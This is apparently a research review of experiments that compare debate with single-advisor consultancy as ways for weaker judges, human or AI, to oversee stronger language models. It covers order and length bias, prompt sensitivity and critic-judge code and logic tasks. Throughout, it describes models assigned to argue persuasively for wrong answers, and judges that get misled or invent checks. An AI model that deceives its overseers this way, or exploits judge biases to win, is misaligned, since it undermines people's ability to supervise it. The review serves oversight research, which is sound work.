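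Poor liars have the opposite effect and make consultancy look better than it should. Khan and colleagues found that their models often conceded when told to defend a wrong answer. If a consultant confessed every time it was wrong, d would be zero and the judge could score close to 100% without any skill at detecting deception. Slightly rewording the consultant's prompt produced concessions on an extra 3% of questions. That could raise the consultancy score by up to 1.5 points if the judge would otherwise have believed all of those consultants.

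Questioning seems to make a model judge less trusting. Khan and colleagues ran sessions of up to six rounds in which a model questioned the consultant on the judge's behalf. Right and wrong consultants both became less persuasive over the rounds, but accuracy rose, so the judge's agreement with wrong consultants must have fallen faster. The researchers suggest that the extra questions made the judge less inclined to agree with the consultant. Since extra rounds didn't improve accuracy in debate, longer sessions narrowed the gap between debate and consultancy.

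Asking the same model for several verdicts and taking the majority widened the gap. Debate accuracy rose by about four points, while consultancy accuracy fell by up to half a point. Majority voting corrects errors that a judge makes occasionally but reinforces errors that it makes most of the time. If a judge believes a particular wrong consultant 70% of the time, the majority of three independent votes will favor that consultant 78% of the time.

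Several qualities can make an advisor more persuasive, such as better quotations, clearer reasoning and a more assured tone. No published experiment appears to have changed only how confident the advisor sounds in both debate and consultancy, so the effect of tone on the gap is unknown. The available evidence is indirect. Michael and colleagues found that rhetoric and style helped mislead the judge in 8% of wrong verdicts in each format, but that is only about two cases each. In the COVID-19 experiment, two language models classified the advisors' methods of persuasion. Emotional appeals and attempts to build rapport were rare in both formats, but the classification didn't measure how certain the advisors sounded.

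A confident tone would probably make a judge agree more often with consultants, whether they are right or wrong. Like any other source of trust, it would change the consultancy score only if it helped one group more than the other. In debate, the effect should cancel out if both advisors sound equally confident. Tone could do more harm if the honest debater admits uncertainty and the dishonest one doesn't, because the judge might take the admission as a sign of a weak case.

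### Judges who already have an opinion

Michael and colleagues acknowledge that their experiment did not test judges who already had strong opinions about the question, as people often do. Rahman and colleagues designed the COVID-19 experiment to test such judges. They recruited 34 people in the United States with mainstream views about the disease and 34 sceptics, who believed that the virus was man-made and that vaccines or masks didn't work.

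Each judge first said whether a claim was true or false and how confident they were, then spent three rounds with either two GPT-4o debaters or one GPT-4o consultant. The advisors could cite both reliable sources and misinformation, and the judges didn't have access to those sources. Judges' accuracy rose from 63.2% before debate to 70.1% after it, but fell from 61.4% to 60.0% with consultancy.

The session counts show how often judges ended up agreeing with the consultant, depending on whether the consultant had defended their first answer:

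| The consultant | Agreement when the consultant was right | Agreement when the consultant was wrong | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| Defended the judge's first answer | 90% | 81% | 9 points |
| Opposed the judge's first answer | 75% | 51% | 24 points |

Judges accepted a consultant who agreed with them almost regardless of whether their shared answer was right. They were better at telling right from wrong when the consultant disagreed with them, but a consultant arguing for a wrong answer still talked them out of a correct one about half the time.

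Judges have more trouble judging consultants who share their initial view. If each group had contained equal numbers of right and wrong consultants, judges would have scored about 54% with consultants who agreed with them and 62% with those who disagreed. The overall scores were 61.3% and 58.7%, the reverse order, because most judges started out right, so consultants who agreed with them were also right more often.

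The debate advantage was 15.2 points among judges with mainstream views and a statistically insignificant 4.7 points among sceptics. The two groups agreed with right consultants at similar rates, 86% and 82%. But mainstream judges agreed with 71% of wrong consultants, compared with 53% for sceptics. Perhaps people who accept mainstream science are also readier to accept an argument that comes with citations, though the experiment didn't test this. When Rahman and colleagues allowed for differences between individual participants, the two groups' accuracy in consultancy did not differ significantly (p = 0.11).

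Mainstream judges did better in debates than in consultancies almost entirely because they were less likely to abandon a correct first answer. Judges who began with the right answer kept it in 87% of debates, but in only 64% of consultancies, where they heard from a single advisor. Those who began with the wrong answer corrected it at about the same rate in both, 43% of debates and 42% of consultancies.

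Firm opinions partly protected judges from a misleading consultant. Debate's advantage over consultancy was about 20 points among judges whose initial confidence was below 40 out of 100, 10 points in the middle range, and 7 points among those above 70. Judges who started with the correct answer abandoned it in 27% of consultancies when they were sure of it and in 41% when they were least confident. Experiments that choose questions on which the judge has no opinion may therefore measure consultancy where a lone advisor has the most influence. Carro and colleagues also found that people who began with less confidence gained more from debate, but the difference was only about four points and could have been due to chance.

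The COVID-19 comparison could exaggerate debate's advantage because the debate judges were more practised and perhaps more careful. All 68 judges took part in consultancy first, and the researchers then chose 51 of them for the debates, partly because they had engaged thoughtfully with the earlier task. The debate judges' accuracy before seeing any arguments was only 1.8 points higher, but that doesn't measure how well they evaluate arguments.

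### Model judges with an assigned point of view

Experimenters can also give a model judge an opinion by writing it into the instructions. Carro and colleagues told Claude Sonnet 4 to hold either a true or a false general belief about a topic. One false belief was that supersonic passenger aircraft had never existed. The judge chose between two more specific statements, once before hearing the advisors and once after.

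| Judge's assigned belief | Before debate | After debate | Before consultancy | After consultancy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| True | 91% | 93% | 92% | 75% |
| False | 13% | 8% | 11% | 21% |

Debate made the judge slightly more likely to keep its assigned belief, whether or not the belief was true, while consultancy moved it away from that belief in both cases. After the session, debate led consultancy by about 18 points when the assigned belief was true and trailed it by 13 points when the belief was false. On average, debate led by about three points, which was not significant.

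A lone advisor can help when the judge starts out wrong. In debate, a judge with a false belief can always side with the advisor who argues for it, but in consultancy, half of these judges hear only the case for the correct answer. An experiment with mostly such judges would measure higher accuracy in consultancy than in debate.

It isn't clear how far this applies to people. In the same study, debate helped human judges, while consultancy only made them more confident. The model was also instructed to answer from its assigned perspective but to change its answer if the arguments were strong enough. Carro and colleagues acknowledge that some of the results may reflect how the model balanced these two instructions.

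Rahman and colleagues gave GPT-4o fuller identities, copying the age, education, politics and COVID-19 beliefs of their human participants. This changed how often its verdicts matched those of the human judges much more in consultancy than in debate. Agreement rose from 52.2% to 64.7% in consultancy and fell slightly, from 67.9% to 66.1%, in debate.

The identities did make the model more accurate in debate. It scored 69.8% without one and 77.3% with one, or 78.5% if the debaters also knew the judge's identity and could adapt their arguments to it. Debate beat consultancy for all five kinds of judge in the study, including people. The largest gap was 19 points, for Qwen2.5-7B, a small model with no assigned identity. Its consultancy score was about 52%, so it agreed with right consultants only about three points more often than with wrong ones.

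### When trust pays

If consultants are right with probability r instead of half the time, the score becomes:

C = r × h + (1 − r) × (1 − d)

Suppose r is 75%, as it might be when the consultant gives its own best answer. A judge who always agrees now scores 75% instead of 50%, so it looks fairly competent rather than useless, though it is just as credulous. Each percentage-point increase in how often a judge trusts both right and wrong consultants adds half a point to its score.

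In *Confirmation Bias*, Recchia, Mangat and colleagues (2026) tested people in this more forgiving situation. They gave 106 freelancers in the United Kingdom 48 difficult questions about contract law, evidence law, surgery and Lojban, an invented language. For each question, participants gave an initial probability, read GPT-4's answer and revised their estimate. They then researched online for about 20 minutes before giving a final probability. Participants knew that GPT-4 was right most of the time but not always, and it was right on 75% of the questions.

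Half the participants also received a list of research questions from GPT-4 to help them check its answer. Accuracy was 73% with the list and 74% without it, so neither group did better than if it had always agreed with GPT-4. Experts thought only 39% of the suggested questions were likely to lead a non-expert towards the correct answer, which may explain why the list didn't help.

Researching a question made participants more confident in GPT-4's answer even when it was wrong, though less so than when it was right. Many treated a failure to find contradictory information as confirmation. One participant, unable to settle a legal question, wrote of having "no choice but to lean towards the answer AI provided". Recchia and colleagues call this confirmation bias, the tendency to seek and favour evidence for an existing belief. An alternative explanation is that people who know the advisor is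 usually right, and who can't find anything against its answer, have a fairly good reason to trust it. But they can't use that reasoning to identify the cases where the advisor is wrong, which a supervisor most needs to catch.

The same strategy may explain an earlier success. In 2022, Samuel Bowman and colleagues reported that people working with a chatbot answered difficult questions better than either people or the chatbot alone. Recchia and colleagues reanalysed the conversations about factual exam questions and found that people who answered correctly had exchanged fewer messages with the chatbot than those who answered incorrectly, an average of 4.5 compared with 5.6. Accuracy was highest when people didn't consult it at all. Recchia and colleagues suggest that participants answered when they knew the answer and otherwise deferred to the chatbot. Harder questions may also have led to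 longer conversations, so the message counts alone don't prove this. If deference explains part of the success, that part isn't evidence that people could tell when the chatbot was wrong.

Neither analysis included a debate, but in a smaller experiment some people saw arguments for both sides. Recchia, Mangat and colleagues (2025), in a longer version of *Confirmation bias*, asked 192 online workers to answer four questions each with help from GPT-3.5. Half the workers first read a short argument for each of the two answers. Everyone then questioned the model freely.

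Reading both arguments made people less inclined to adopt the answer that GPT-3.5 gave when asked directly. Someone who began with 50% confidence in that answer would have ended at about 74% after reading both arguments, compared with 83% without them. Those who read both were also more accurate when the model's answer was wrong, although the researchers hadn't planned that comparison.

Overall accuracy was 73% with the two arguments and 69% without them, but the planned test found no significant benefit. GPT-3.5 alone scored 75%. Because its answer was wrong on only a quarter of the questions, an improvement confined to those questions would raise overall accuracy half as much as it would in assigned consultancy, where the advisor argues for the wrong answer half the time.

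## Do the order and length of arguments distort the debate score?

In a debate, the judge has to read one argument before the other, and one of them may be longer. A judge swayed by order or length will make mistakes unrelated to the quality of the arguments. Consultancy offers fewer opportunities for such mistakes because the judge hears only one advisor. Most published comparisons balance the order and limit the length, and under those conditions order probably makes debate's advantage look slightly too small, though a less careful design could make it look much too large.

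### How order changes the score

Suppose a judge with position bias picks the first answer regardless of the arguments on a share b of the questions, and is right with probability a on the rest. If the correct answer comes first half the time, the judge's accuracy is:

(1 − b)a + b/2

If the correct answer always comes first, it is:

(1 − b)a + b

With a = 0.8 and b = 0.2, the scores are 74% and 84%. An unbiased judge would score 80%, so the same bias lowers the score by six points in one design and raises it by four in the other. If the correct answer always came second, the biased judge would score 64%.

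Order bias can also affect consultancy, because the judge still sees the two possible answers listed in some order. The table shows how bias changes the scores of a judge who would otherwise score 80% in debate and 60% in consultancy.

| Position bias | Place of the correct answer | Debate | Consultancy | Debate advantage |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | Any | 80% | 60% | 20 points |
| b = 0.2 in both formats | First half the time | 74% | 58% | 16 points |
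| b = 0.2 in both formats | Always first | 84% | 68% | 16 points |
| b = 0.2 in debate only | First half the time | 74% | 60% | 14 points |
| b = 0.2 in debate only | Always first | 84% | 60% | 24 points |

If the judge is equally biased in both formats, the gap between debate and consultancy shrinks in either design, because on a fifth of the questions the judge no longer uses what the advisors wrote. Only one of these examples exaggerates debate's advantage, the one where the judge is biased only in debate and the correct answer always comes first.

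### How biased are the judges?

When Khan and colleagues swapped the answers, GPT-3.5-Turbo showed the largest bias in every format. People who had read a transcript showed little bias, about as much as GPT-4-Turbo, but they were noticeably more biased when they answered without any advisor. Judges may therefore choose by position when they have little other information. If so, the formula overstates the damage in a balanced design, because choosing by position does not lower accuracy on questions where the judge would otherwise have guessed.

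GPT-4-Turbo's stated confidence suggests that uncertainty only partly explains why its verdict sometimes changed when the answers were swapped. The researchers expected its confidence to be close to 50% in those cases. It was lower on average than in other cases, but in 25% of them the model was still more than 98% confident. Discarding low-confidence verdicts would therefore leave many that depended on position.

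Newer models still show position bias. *Disentangling and Mitigating Biases in LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluation of Summaries* (2026) tested four model judges on 1,200 pairs of summaries each, showing every pair in both orders. When the judges had to choose a winner, the share of pairs in which they picked the same position both times ranged from 24% (GPT-OSS-120b) to 53% (DeepSeek-V3.1). The rates may be lower for debates, because two summaries of the same text can be almost equally good, whereas only one of two debaters defends the right answer.

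A judge can also be sensitive to order without favoring the first or second argument overall. In *Assessing and Explaining the Persuadability of Large Language Models* (2026), model judges decided legal disputes after reading arguments for both parties. Reversing the order changed the winner in 11% to 58% of trials, depending on the model. GPT-5.1 chose the party presented first 50.9% of the time, yet reversing the order changed its verdict in 17% of trials. Some of those changes were probably random. Without any arguments, the model gave its usual verdict for a case 93% of the time, so two identical runs could disagree in up to 13% of trials.

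Sensitivity to the order of the answers can't inflate a score if the judge favours the first answer on half of the affected questions and the second on the other half. If b is the share of questions affected and a is the accuracy on the rest, overall accuracy is then (1 − b)a + b/2, wherever the experimenters put the correct answer.

### What swapping the answers does

Khan and colleagues had the model judge read each debate twice, the second time with the debaters' names and the order of their arguments swapped. To allow this, the prompts never told debaters whether they were A or B, so their arguments contained no names or letters that would reveal the swap. Judges who question the debaters often use those names, so for the human trials the researchers ran the debates again in both positions.

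They warned that model judges' accuracy could be artificially high without this step. Kenton and colleagues report in a footnote, citing a private communication, that the earlier team always put the correct answer first when it used only one order. A judge who preferred the first answer would then have scored higher because of that bias, as in the 84% example. But the main results came from both orders, so they don't contain this error.

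Kenton and colleagues then tested whether using both answer orders was worth doubling the number of judgments. The single-order version randomised whether the correct answer came first, while the two-order version added a new debate with the positions exchanged. Mean accuracy didn't differ significantly between the two, but using both orders slightly reduced the variance.

However, Kenton and colleagues also found that many judges tended to choose the first answer or the second, even though the prompt reminded them that the order was random. This preference was stronger in debate than in the other formats. One reason could be that the debater called Alice always defended the first answer and spoke first, so a preference for the first name, answer or argument would push the verdict in the same direction, whereas in consultancy only the list of answers has an order.

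The formula explains how the judges could be biased even though swapping made no difference to their accuracy. Randomising the order and using both orders each put the correct answer first half the time, so the expected score is the same. A judge with a = 0.8 and b = 0.2 would score 84% in one order and 64% in the other, for an average of 74%, six points below an unbiased judge. Swapping prevents the bias from systematically favouring the correct answer, but it doesn't recover the accuracy lost on questions the judge decided by position. Kenton and colleagues conclude that randomising is enough, which is reasonable if the aim is a fair average.

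### Does the last speaker have an advantage?

Experimenters can swap the order of the arguments in a finished transcript only if the debaters wrote simultaneously, without seeing each other's arguments for that round. In a sequential debate, the second speaker replies to the first, so swapping the order would put the reply before the argument it answers. To test the reverse order, experimenters have to run a new debate. Sequential turns also give the second speaker an extra opportunity to attack and the last word.

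In *AI Debaters are More Persuasive*, Carro, Mester and colleagues (2025) tested whether speaking order affects who wins a debate. Four models, including OpenAI's o3 and Claude Sonnet 4, debated 145 subjective questions, most of them moral dilemmas, and Claude 3.5 Haiku judged. Each of the six pairings of models held 290 sequential debates. In five of the pairings, the second speaker won significantly more than the roughly half expected if order made no difference.

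The second speaker's advantage may not come only from having the last word. The first speaker in each debate chose which side to defend after reading a description of a judge whose views conflicted with its own. Models often switched to the side that this imaginary judge would favour. The real judge had instructions to be objective, and in sequential debates it picked the same side of a given question about 86% of the time, whichever models were debating. So the second speaker may sometimes have won because it was left with the side that the real judge already preferred. The questions had no correct answers, so the experiment can't show how sequential turns affect accuracy.

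Kenton and colleagues found no significant difference in accuracy between sequential and simultaneous debates. They took this to mean that any advantage from speaking second is unimportant. That may be true for the average score. But if the correct debater speaks second half the time, the advantage helps the right side about as often as the wrong one, so most of its effect on accuracy cancels out. The second speaker could still win more often than the first.

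Evidence from human judges suggests the opposite. In *AI Safety via Debate is Compromised by Cognitive Biases*, Liu, Rashkovan and colleagues (2026) had 369 people each read one debate between language models about who committed the crime in a detective story. The two sides alternated through an opening account, an argument and a rebuttal. Judges were right 63% of the time when the side accusing the real culprit spoke first, but 41% when it spoke second (p < 0.001).

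If order alone caused that difference, b would be 0.22, and the judges would have been right on only about 53% of the other questions. But the experiment used only four stories, and the speaking order was the same in every debate about a given story. The side with the right answer spoke first in two stories and second in the other two. Perhaps the stories where it spoke first were easier to solve. The p-value doesn't rule this out, because adding more judges doesn't add more stories. To separate the two explanations, the researchers would have to run each story in both orders.

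The direction of the bias may also depend on the judge. In *AI Debate Aids Assessment of Controversial Claims*, GPT-4o's accuracy in debate was more sensitive to which side spoke first than that of the much smaller Qwen2.5-7B. Khan and colleagues found the opposite, that the weaker model was more biased.

An advantage for the first or last speaker can change only the debate score, because a consultant has no opponent. If the order is random, this advantage will tend to lower the debate score and hide part of debate's lead. If the correct side always gets the favoured turn, the advantage will inflate the lead. Carro and colleagues avoided the problem in their 2026 comparison of debate and consultancy by using simultaneous turns and presenting the arguments in both orders. They cited their earlier result as the reason.

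### Do longer arguments win?

Khan and colleagues noticed a possible length bias when they tried to improve their debaters. In one method, a model criticised a draft argument and the debater revised it. The revised arguments won more often but were also much longer, so the researchers couldn't tell whether the judge was rewarding their quality or their length.

To test the effect of length, researchers ran a tournament in which GPT-4-Turbo and Claude 2.1 each debated with targets of 100, 200 and 300 words per argument. GPT-4-Turbo judged debates on 291 questions, and the researchers calculated ratings from the wins and losses, as in chess. The ratings rose with the number of words, so a debater could win more often simply by writing more. This doesn't prove that the judge's preference was irrational, since a longer argument has room for more quotations and more explanation of a story the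 judge hasn't read.

Length bias also appears outside debates and among human judges. In *MTalk-Bench* (2025), a comparison of AI systems that hold spoken conversations, the measured preference for longer responses was 17.3% for model judges and 12.9% for people.

Liu and colleagues tested the effect of length within a debate by making one side's argument and rebuttal more verbose and leaving the other side's unchanged. This moved verdicts towards the longer side by an estimated 11.1 percentage points, but the effect wasn't statistically significant (95% confidence interval −0.8 to 22.3). The verbose version also contained an additional supporting reason, which could legitimately persuade a judge. The researchers kept only rewritten debates that moved the verdict of at least one of six model judges in the intended direction and none in the opposite direction. A typical long-winded argument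 might therefore have less effect.

The effect on accuracy depends on which debater writes more. Suppose the judge picks the longer argument on a share b of the questions, and the correct debater wrote the longer one with probability g. Then accuracy is:

(1 − b)a + bg

Length bias raises the debate score only if the longer argument is right more often than the judge would be from reading the arguments. For example, if a judge picks the longer argument in 20% of debates and is right in 80% of the rest, and the correct debater writes the longer argument 60% of the time, the score is 76%. An unbiased judge would score 80%.

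In consultancy, there is no rival argument to compare, so length matters only if it changes how far the judge trusts the consultant.

### What word limits can and can't equalise

Word limits should stop one debater from winning by writing more than the other, and should give the judge a similar amount of text in debate and consultancy. A single limit for every advisor can't do both, so Khan and colleagues, like Michael and colleagues, allowed a consultant twice as much text as a debater.

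Khan and colleagues asked debaters for about 100 words per argument and rejected drafts with fewer than 70 or more than 150. They doubled all three numbers for consultants. When too few drafts met the limits, they truncated those that were too long. One debater could still write more than twice as much as the other. But GPT-4-Turbo stayed close to its target, so large differences were probably rare in the main experiments.

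Before settling on these limits, the researchers tried different lengths with human judges. In one experiment with 32 questions, they compared arguments of 80 to 110 words with arguments of 300 to 350. In the next, with 16 questions and 318 judgments, they doubled the consultants' allowance for the first time to check whether debate had been winning because its transcripts were longer, and debate still did better than consultancy.

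Extra text therefore can't explain the whole advantage with human judges. It could still explain part of it, because the researchers changed the questions and the debaters' prompt along with the word limits, so the size of the gap can't be compared with earlier experiments. Human accuracy in debate stayed between 86% and 92% across all the experiments with GPT-4 models and finished transcripts, despite changes in length, prompts and questions. In a survey midway through, 56% of the judges who replied said longer debate arguments were easier to judge, and 38% said length made no difference.

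Kenton and colleagues instead told debaters and consultants to write no more than 150 words per turn. Over three rounds, that allows 900 words from two debaters but only 450 from a consultant, although the consultancy transcript also contains the judge's questions. If judges benefit from more material, the difference favours debate.

Their own results suggest that the benefit of extra words was small. Cutting the sessions from three rounds to one removed about two thirds of the advisors' words but had no significant effect on accuracy in either format. A one-round debate allows 300 words, fewer than a three-round consultancy. But shortening a debate also removes the rebuttals, so this doesn't isolate the effect of length. A better test would give consultants 300 words per turn on the same nine tasks.

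### Which way do the published gaps lean?

For the model judge in the main experiment by Khan and colleagues, any remaining position bias probably hides some of debate's advantage. When the correct answer appears equally often in each position, choosing by position on a fraction b of the questions lowers accuracy by b(a − ½), where a is the judge's accuracy without the bias. This loss is almost zero when accuracy is close to 50%, as it was in consultancy, and larger in debate, where accuracy was much higher. If the judge had chosen by position on 10% of the questions in both formats, the observed gap of 22 points would have been about 24 points without the bias. The correction would be smaller if the judge mostly relied on position when it would otherwise have guessed.

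The human judges in that study showed little position bias and read transcripts with the same maximum length in both formats, so order and length probably explain little of their ten-point gap.

Kenton and colleagues' results are harder to correct because the two distortions work in opposite directions. Position bias was stronger in debate, which would lower the debate score when the order is balanced, while the extra text could have raised it. Without a consultancy condition of equal length, we cannot tell which effect was larger.

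## What happens when the same transcripts are judged with a different prompt or model?

Most experimenters choose the judge model and its prompt before the main run, so their results can't show how much either choice contributed to debate's advantage over consultancy. *Debate Helps Weak Judges Reward Stronger Models* contains the most direct test. The researchers kept the transcripts from one of their experiments and reran only the judge, with a simpler prompt, a larger model or both. With both changes, debate's advantage fell from 14.0 points to 1.9, because the consultancy score rose a lot while the debate score hardly changed.

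### A critic who is free to agree

In these experiments, one model, the proposer, solves a problem and defends its solution. A second copy of the model, the critic, reads the solution and declares whether it is correct. Both then write two rounds of speeches, and the judge decides whether to accept the solution. The critic succeeds by being right about the solution and, unlike an ordinary debater, doesn't have to oppose the other side, so the two often argue for the same verdict. In the largest code experiment, the critic agreed with the proposer 77% of the time.

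The baseline is open consultancy, in which the proposer defends the same solution without a critic. The proposer is therefore wrong only when it failed to solve the problem, which happened on 26% to 40% of problems, depending on the model. The judge asks no questions, so a different judge can read the same transcript.

The researchers also ran a shorter version of each format. In one, the judge sees only the problem and the solution. In the other, it also sees the critic's opening statement but none of the later speeches.

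The code tasks were 976 programming problems from CodeContests+, where a program counts as correct if it passes a set of hidden tests. The logic tasks were 120 puzzles from ARC-AGI-2. Each puzzle shows a few examples of coloured grids before and after a transformation, and the solver has to work out the rule and apply it to a new grid. An answer with even one wrong cell counts as incorrect. Both are visible-information tasks, with no hidden source to quote.

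Reliable answer keys were hard to find. In earlier debates on BigCodeBench, another set of programming problems, judges accepted 90% of the programs that failed the tests, compared with 30% when they saw only the program. The researchers blame the tests. An automated review flagged at least one flaw in 57% of the 1,140 tasks, including tests that rejected valid programs. A judge who correctly accepted one of those programs would have been marked wrong.

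### Why accuracy could mislead

A judge who accepts every solution can look competent if most solutions are correct. The researchers therefore used macro-F1, which scores the judge separately on correct and incorrect solutions and averages the two. For each verdict, the F1 score is:

F1 = 2 × hits ÷ (2 × hits + false alarms + misses)

For the verdict "incorrect", a hit is a wrong solution that the judge rejects, a false alarm is a correct solution that it rejects, and a miss is a wrong solution that it accepts.

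Suppose two judges each assess 100 solutions, of which 75 are correct. The scores below are multiplied by 100.

| Judge | Correct solutions accepted | Wrong solutions rejected | Accuracy | F1, "correct" | F1, "incorrect" | Macro-F1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Accepts everything | 75 of 75 | 0 of 25 | 75% | 86 | 0 | 43 |
| More selective | 55 of 75 | 20 of 25 | 75% | 81 | 62 | 72 |

Both judges are right 75% of the time, but only the second can tell good solutions from bad ones. This matters when comparing formats because consultancy tends to make judges agree with the proposer.

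Macro-F1 also makes the gaps look larger than they would in most other debate experiments. In the largest code experiment, debate's advantage of 14.0 macro-F1 points corresponds to about 7 points of accuracy, from roughly 81% to 88%. In the two logic experiments, debate's advantage was about 11 points of accuracy.

### Which judges gained from a critic?

The researchers tested five pairings of a stronger advisor with a weaker judge. The numbers in the Qwen and gpt-oss names are the models' approximate sizes in billions of parameters. The last column, calculated from the published error counts, compares the critic's own macro-F1 with the judge's macro-F1 when the judge saw only the solution.

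| Advisors | Judge | Task | Problems solved alone (advisor, judge) | Debate advantage in macro-F1 (95% interval) | Critic's lead over the judge |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3.5-122B | Qwen3.5-35B | Code | 74%, 65% | +14.0 (10.5 to 17.8) | About +19 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | Gemini 3 Flash | Logic | 63%, 13% | +14.0 (6.1 to 22.7) | About +16 |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | Claude Opus 4.5 | Logic | 61%, 29% | +15.7 (6.2 to 25.8) | About +12 |
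| gpt-oss-120B | gpt-oss-20B | Code | 68%, 59% | +1.4 (−0.9 to 3.7) | About −6 |
| Qwen3.5-35B | Qwen3-4B | Code | 65%, 52% | −0.2 (−3.4 to 3.1) | About +1 |

*When does debate help a weak judge?* summarises these same experiments, so the two works count as one piece of evidence.

In the three pairings where debate helped, judges accepted fewer wrong solutions. These errors made up 16% to 28% of all verdicts in consultancy and 8% to 19% in debate, while the share of correct solutions that judges rejected changed by less than three percentage points. If the verdicts were used to train a model, accepting fewer wrong solutions would be more valuable than rejecting fewer correct ones, because accepting a wrong solution rewards the model for flawed work.

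For the other two pairings, the experiment could reliably detect only gains larger than about three to five points, so a small benefit from debate is still possible.

### Changing only the judge

The rerun used the transcripts from the first pairing, in which Qwen3.5-122B played both advisors. The researchers tried two prompts and two judges, one of which was also Qwen3.5-122B. Each column covers 973 to 976 problems.

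| What the judge read | Original prompt, 35B judge | Simpler prompt, 35B judge | Original prompt, 122B judge | Simpler prompt, 122B judge |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Solution only | 66.1 | 74.6 | 80.1 | 78.8 |
| Consultancy | 69.2 | 77.4 | 80.5 | 82.0 |
| Solution and critic's opening | 84.6 | 84.7 | 84.7 | 84.6 |
| Debate | 83.3 | 84.7 | 83.7 | 83.9 |
| Debate advantage (95% interval) | 14.0 (10.5 to 17.8) | 7.3 (4.5 to 10.3) | 3.3 (0.8 to 5.8) | 1.9 (−0.5 to 4.4) |

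Simplifying the 35B judge's prompt raised the consultancy score by 8.2 points and the debate score by 1.4, though the debate increase could be chance. This shrank debate's advantage by 6.7 points, so nearly half of the original advantage depended on the prompt. Using the larger judge with the original prompt shrank the advantage more, raising the consultancy score by 11.3 points and the debate score by 0.4.

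The effects of the two changes overlap. Separately, they reduce debate's advantage by 6.7 and 10.7 points, which add up to more than the original 14.0, but together they reduce it by 12.1. The larger judge already did well in consultancy and gained little from the simpler prompt. With both changes, the remaining advantage is no longer statistically significant.

Elasky, Nakasako and Goyal treat 7.3 points as the better estimate of what an independent critic contributes with the 35B judge. That is reasonable for measuring a critic's value, because the original prompt lowered the consultancy score. But the new estimate also depends on the choice of prompt. The researchers tried only two, and a third might raise the consultancy score further.

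The debate score was probably so stable because judges largely adopted the critic's verdict. In all three pairings where debate helped, the judge's macro-F1 was within three points of the critic's. In the rerun, the critic's own verdicts would have scored about 86, slightly higher than any judge's. Someone who trusted this critic could have skipped the judge. That wouldn't be safe with a critic that had a reason to deceive, but these experiments didn't include one, because the critic's instructions rewarded it for assessing the solution correctly.

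Almost all of the critic's contribution came from its opening statement. In the pairings where debate helped, judges reached the same verdict with and without the later speeches on 94% to 99% of problems. With the Qwen models, the full debate was no more accurate than the version with only the critic's opening, and it used roughly twice as many tokens, about 60,000 per problem.

Changing the judge can also reverse the ranking of two formats. In *Collaborative Disagreement Resolution for Scalable Oversight* (2026), GPT-4o and Claude Sonnet 4 either debated or worked through their disagreement step by step towards a consensus. The collaborative format did better than debate by 6.3% on average with the weakest judge, but worse by 3.7% and 2.8% with two stronger judges. This comparison did not include consultancy.

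### What was wrong with the original prompt?

The simpler prompt left out four instructions about how to judge a program:

- Trace the program by hand on at least one example before deciding.
- Treat the proposer's defence of its own program as biased.
- Reject a program only after finding a specific input on which it fails.
- When in doubt, lean towards accepting the program.

Only some of the instructions that the researchers call sceptical fit that description. Telling the judge to trace an example and distrust the proposer encourages it to look for faults, but telling it to require a failing input and to accept when in doubt makes rejecting anything harder.

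The researchers tried a simpler prompt after reading debates in which both advisors correctly endorsed a program but the judge overruled them. In one case, the judge claimed that the program would overwrite the last item in a list, although the line just above the supposed mistake prevents this. The judge then traced the same example twice and got two different outputs, both wrong. The original prompt's demand for a worked check seemed to encourage the judge to invent bugs.

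Removing the instructions mainly helped consultancy, contrary to the researchers' expectations. They suggest that the original prompt led the smaller judge to reject too many correct programs when it was given only the proposer's side. *When does debate help a weak judge?* gives the same explanation and describes a large increase in such mistakes.

The error counts don't fit that explanation well. With the original prompt, the consultancy judge wrongly rejected a correct program in only 3.5% of its verdicts, but wrongly accepted a faulty one in 16.0%. Eliminating every wrongful rejection would have raised its macro-F1 from about 69 to 73, well short of the 77.4 it reached with the simpler prompt. So the judge must have rejected more faulty programs with the simpler prompt. To reach 77.4 with wrongful rejections still at 3.5%, wrongful acceptances would have to fall to about 12%.

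The two instructions that favour acceptance could explain this. If a judge can reject a program only by producing a failing input, rejection is much easier in debate, where the critic may supply one. In consultancy, the judge has to find the input itself, and a small model often can't. The rule would affect a larger judge less, since it is better at finding faults unaided.

This explanation is untested because the researchers removed all four instructions at once. Removing them one at a time, on the same transcripts, would show which ones lowered the consultancy score.

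The simpler prompt wasn't better for every judge. With gpt-oss-20B, the score fell in every format, by 5.5 points in debate and by 2.4 in consultancy, though the consultancy drop could be chance. Part of the loss came from how the model presented its answers. The share of debate verdicts that were laid out readably fell from over 99% to 87%, so the longer instructions had apparently helped with layout. Debate's advantage over consultancy went from +1.4 to −1.6 points, but neither figure differs significantly from zero.

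The researchers didn't try the simpler prompt on the logic puzzles. The advantages of 14.0 and 15.7 points there could also depend on the prompt, though those judges had different instructions.

### Does the judge check what the critic says?

A critic can help only if the judge uses its objections. To see how judges reached their verdicts, the researchers had Claude Opus review samples of the judges' written reasoning and record whether the judge had done its own checking, for example by tracing the code or deriving the rule for a puzzle. The table shows the share of correct verdicts in which the judge had done its own checking.

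| Judge | Solution only | Consultancy | Solution and critic's opening | Debate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3.5-35B | 94% | 99% | 97% | 98% |
| Gemini 3 Flash | 78% | 88% | 100% | 91% |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 98% | 100% | 100% | 100% |
| gpt-oss-20B | 67% | 82% | 16% | 31% |
| Qwen3-4B | 61% | 67% | 25% | 53% |

The three judges that benefited from debate nearly always did their own checking. The other two checked much less when there was a critic. gpt-oss-20B checked 67% to 82% of the time without a critic and 16% to 31% with one, even though the original prompt required it to trace an example every time. Judges also didn't always follow the instruction to trust only verified quotes.

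The samples for the code tasks contained 51 to 89 verdicts each, so the rates are uncertain by about 10 to 13 points. The fall for gpt-oss-20B is too large for sampling error to explain, but smaller differences in the table may be due to sampling error. No person has checked the reviewer's classifications.

In one gpt-oss debate, the proposer's program printed 4 for an input of zero, where the right answer was 1. The critic pointed out that the program failed on zero but misstated the output. The judge replied with a table of checks in which the program handled zero as a special case and printed 1. The program had no such special case, but the judge accepted the program with 99% confidence.

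The paper's main example of a successful debate is less convincing. The task was to build a tree with a given number of nodes and a given total for the sizes of its branches, or to report that no such tree exists. The program tried to build trees for some totals that were too small. According to the researchers, the critic pointed out the correct minimum and the judge confirmed it with its own example. But in the full transcript, which the paper reproduces, the critic tells the judge that the program is correct. The judge finds the failing example itself and marks the critic wrong as well. The critic had worked out the correct minimum in its reasoning but kept to the position it had already declared. The transcript doesn't show whether the judge could read that reasoning.

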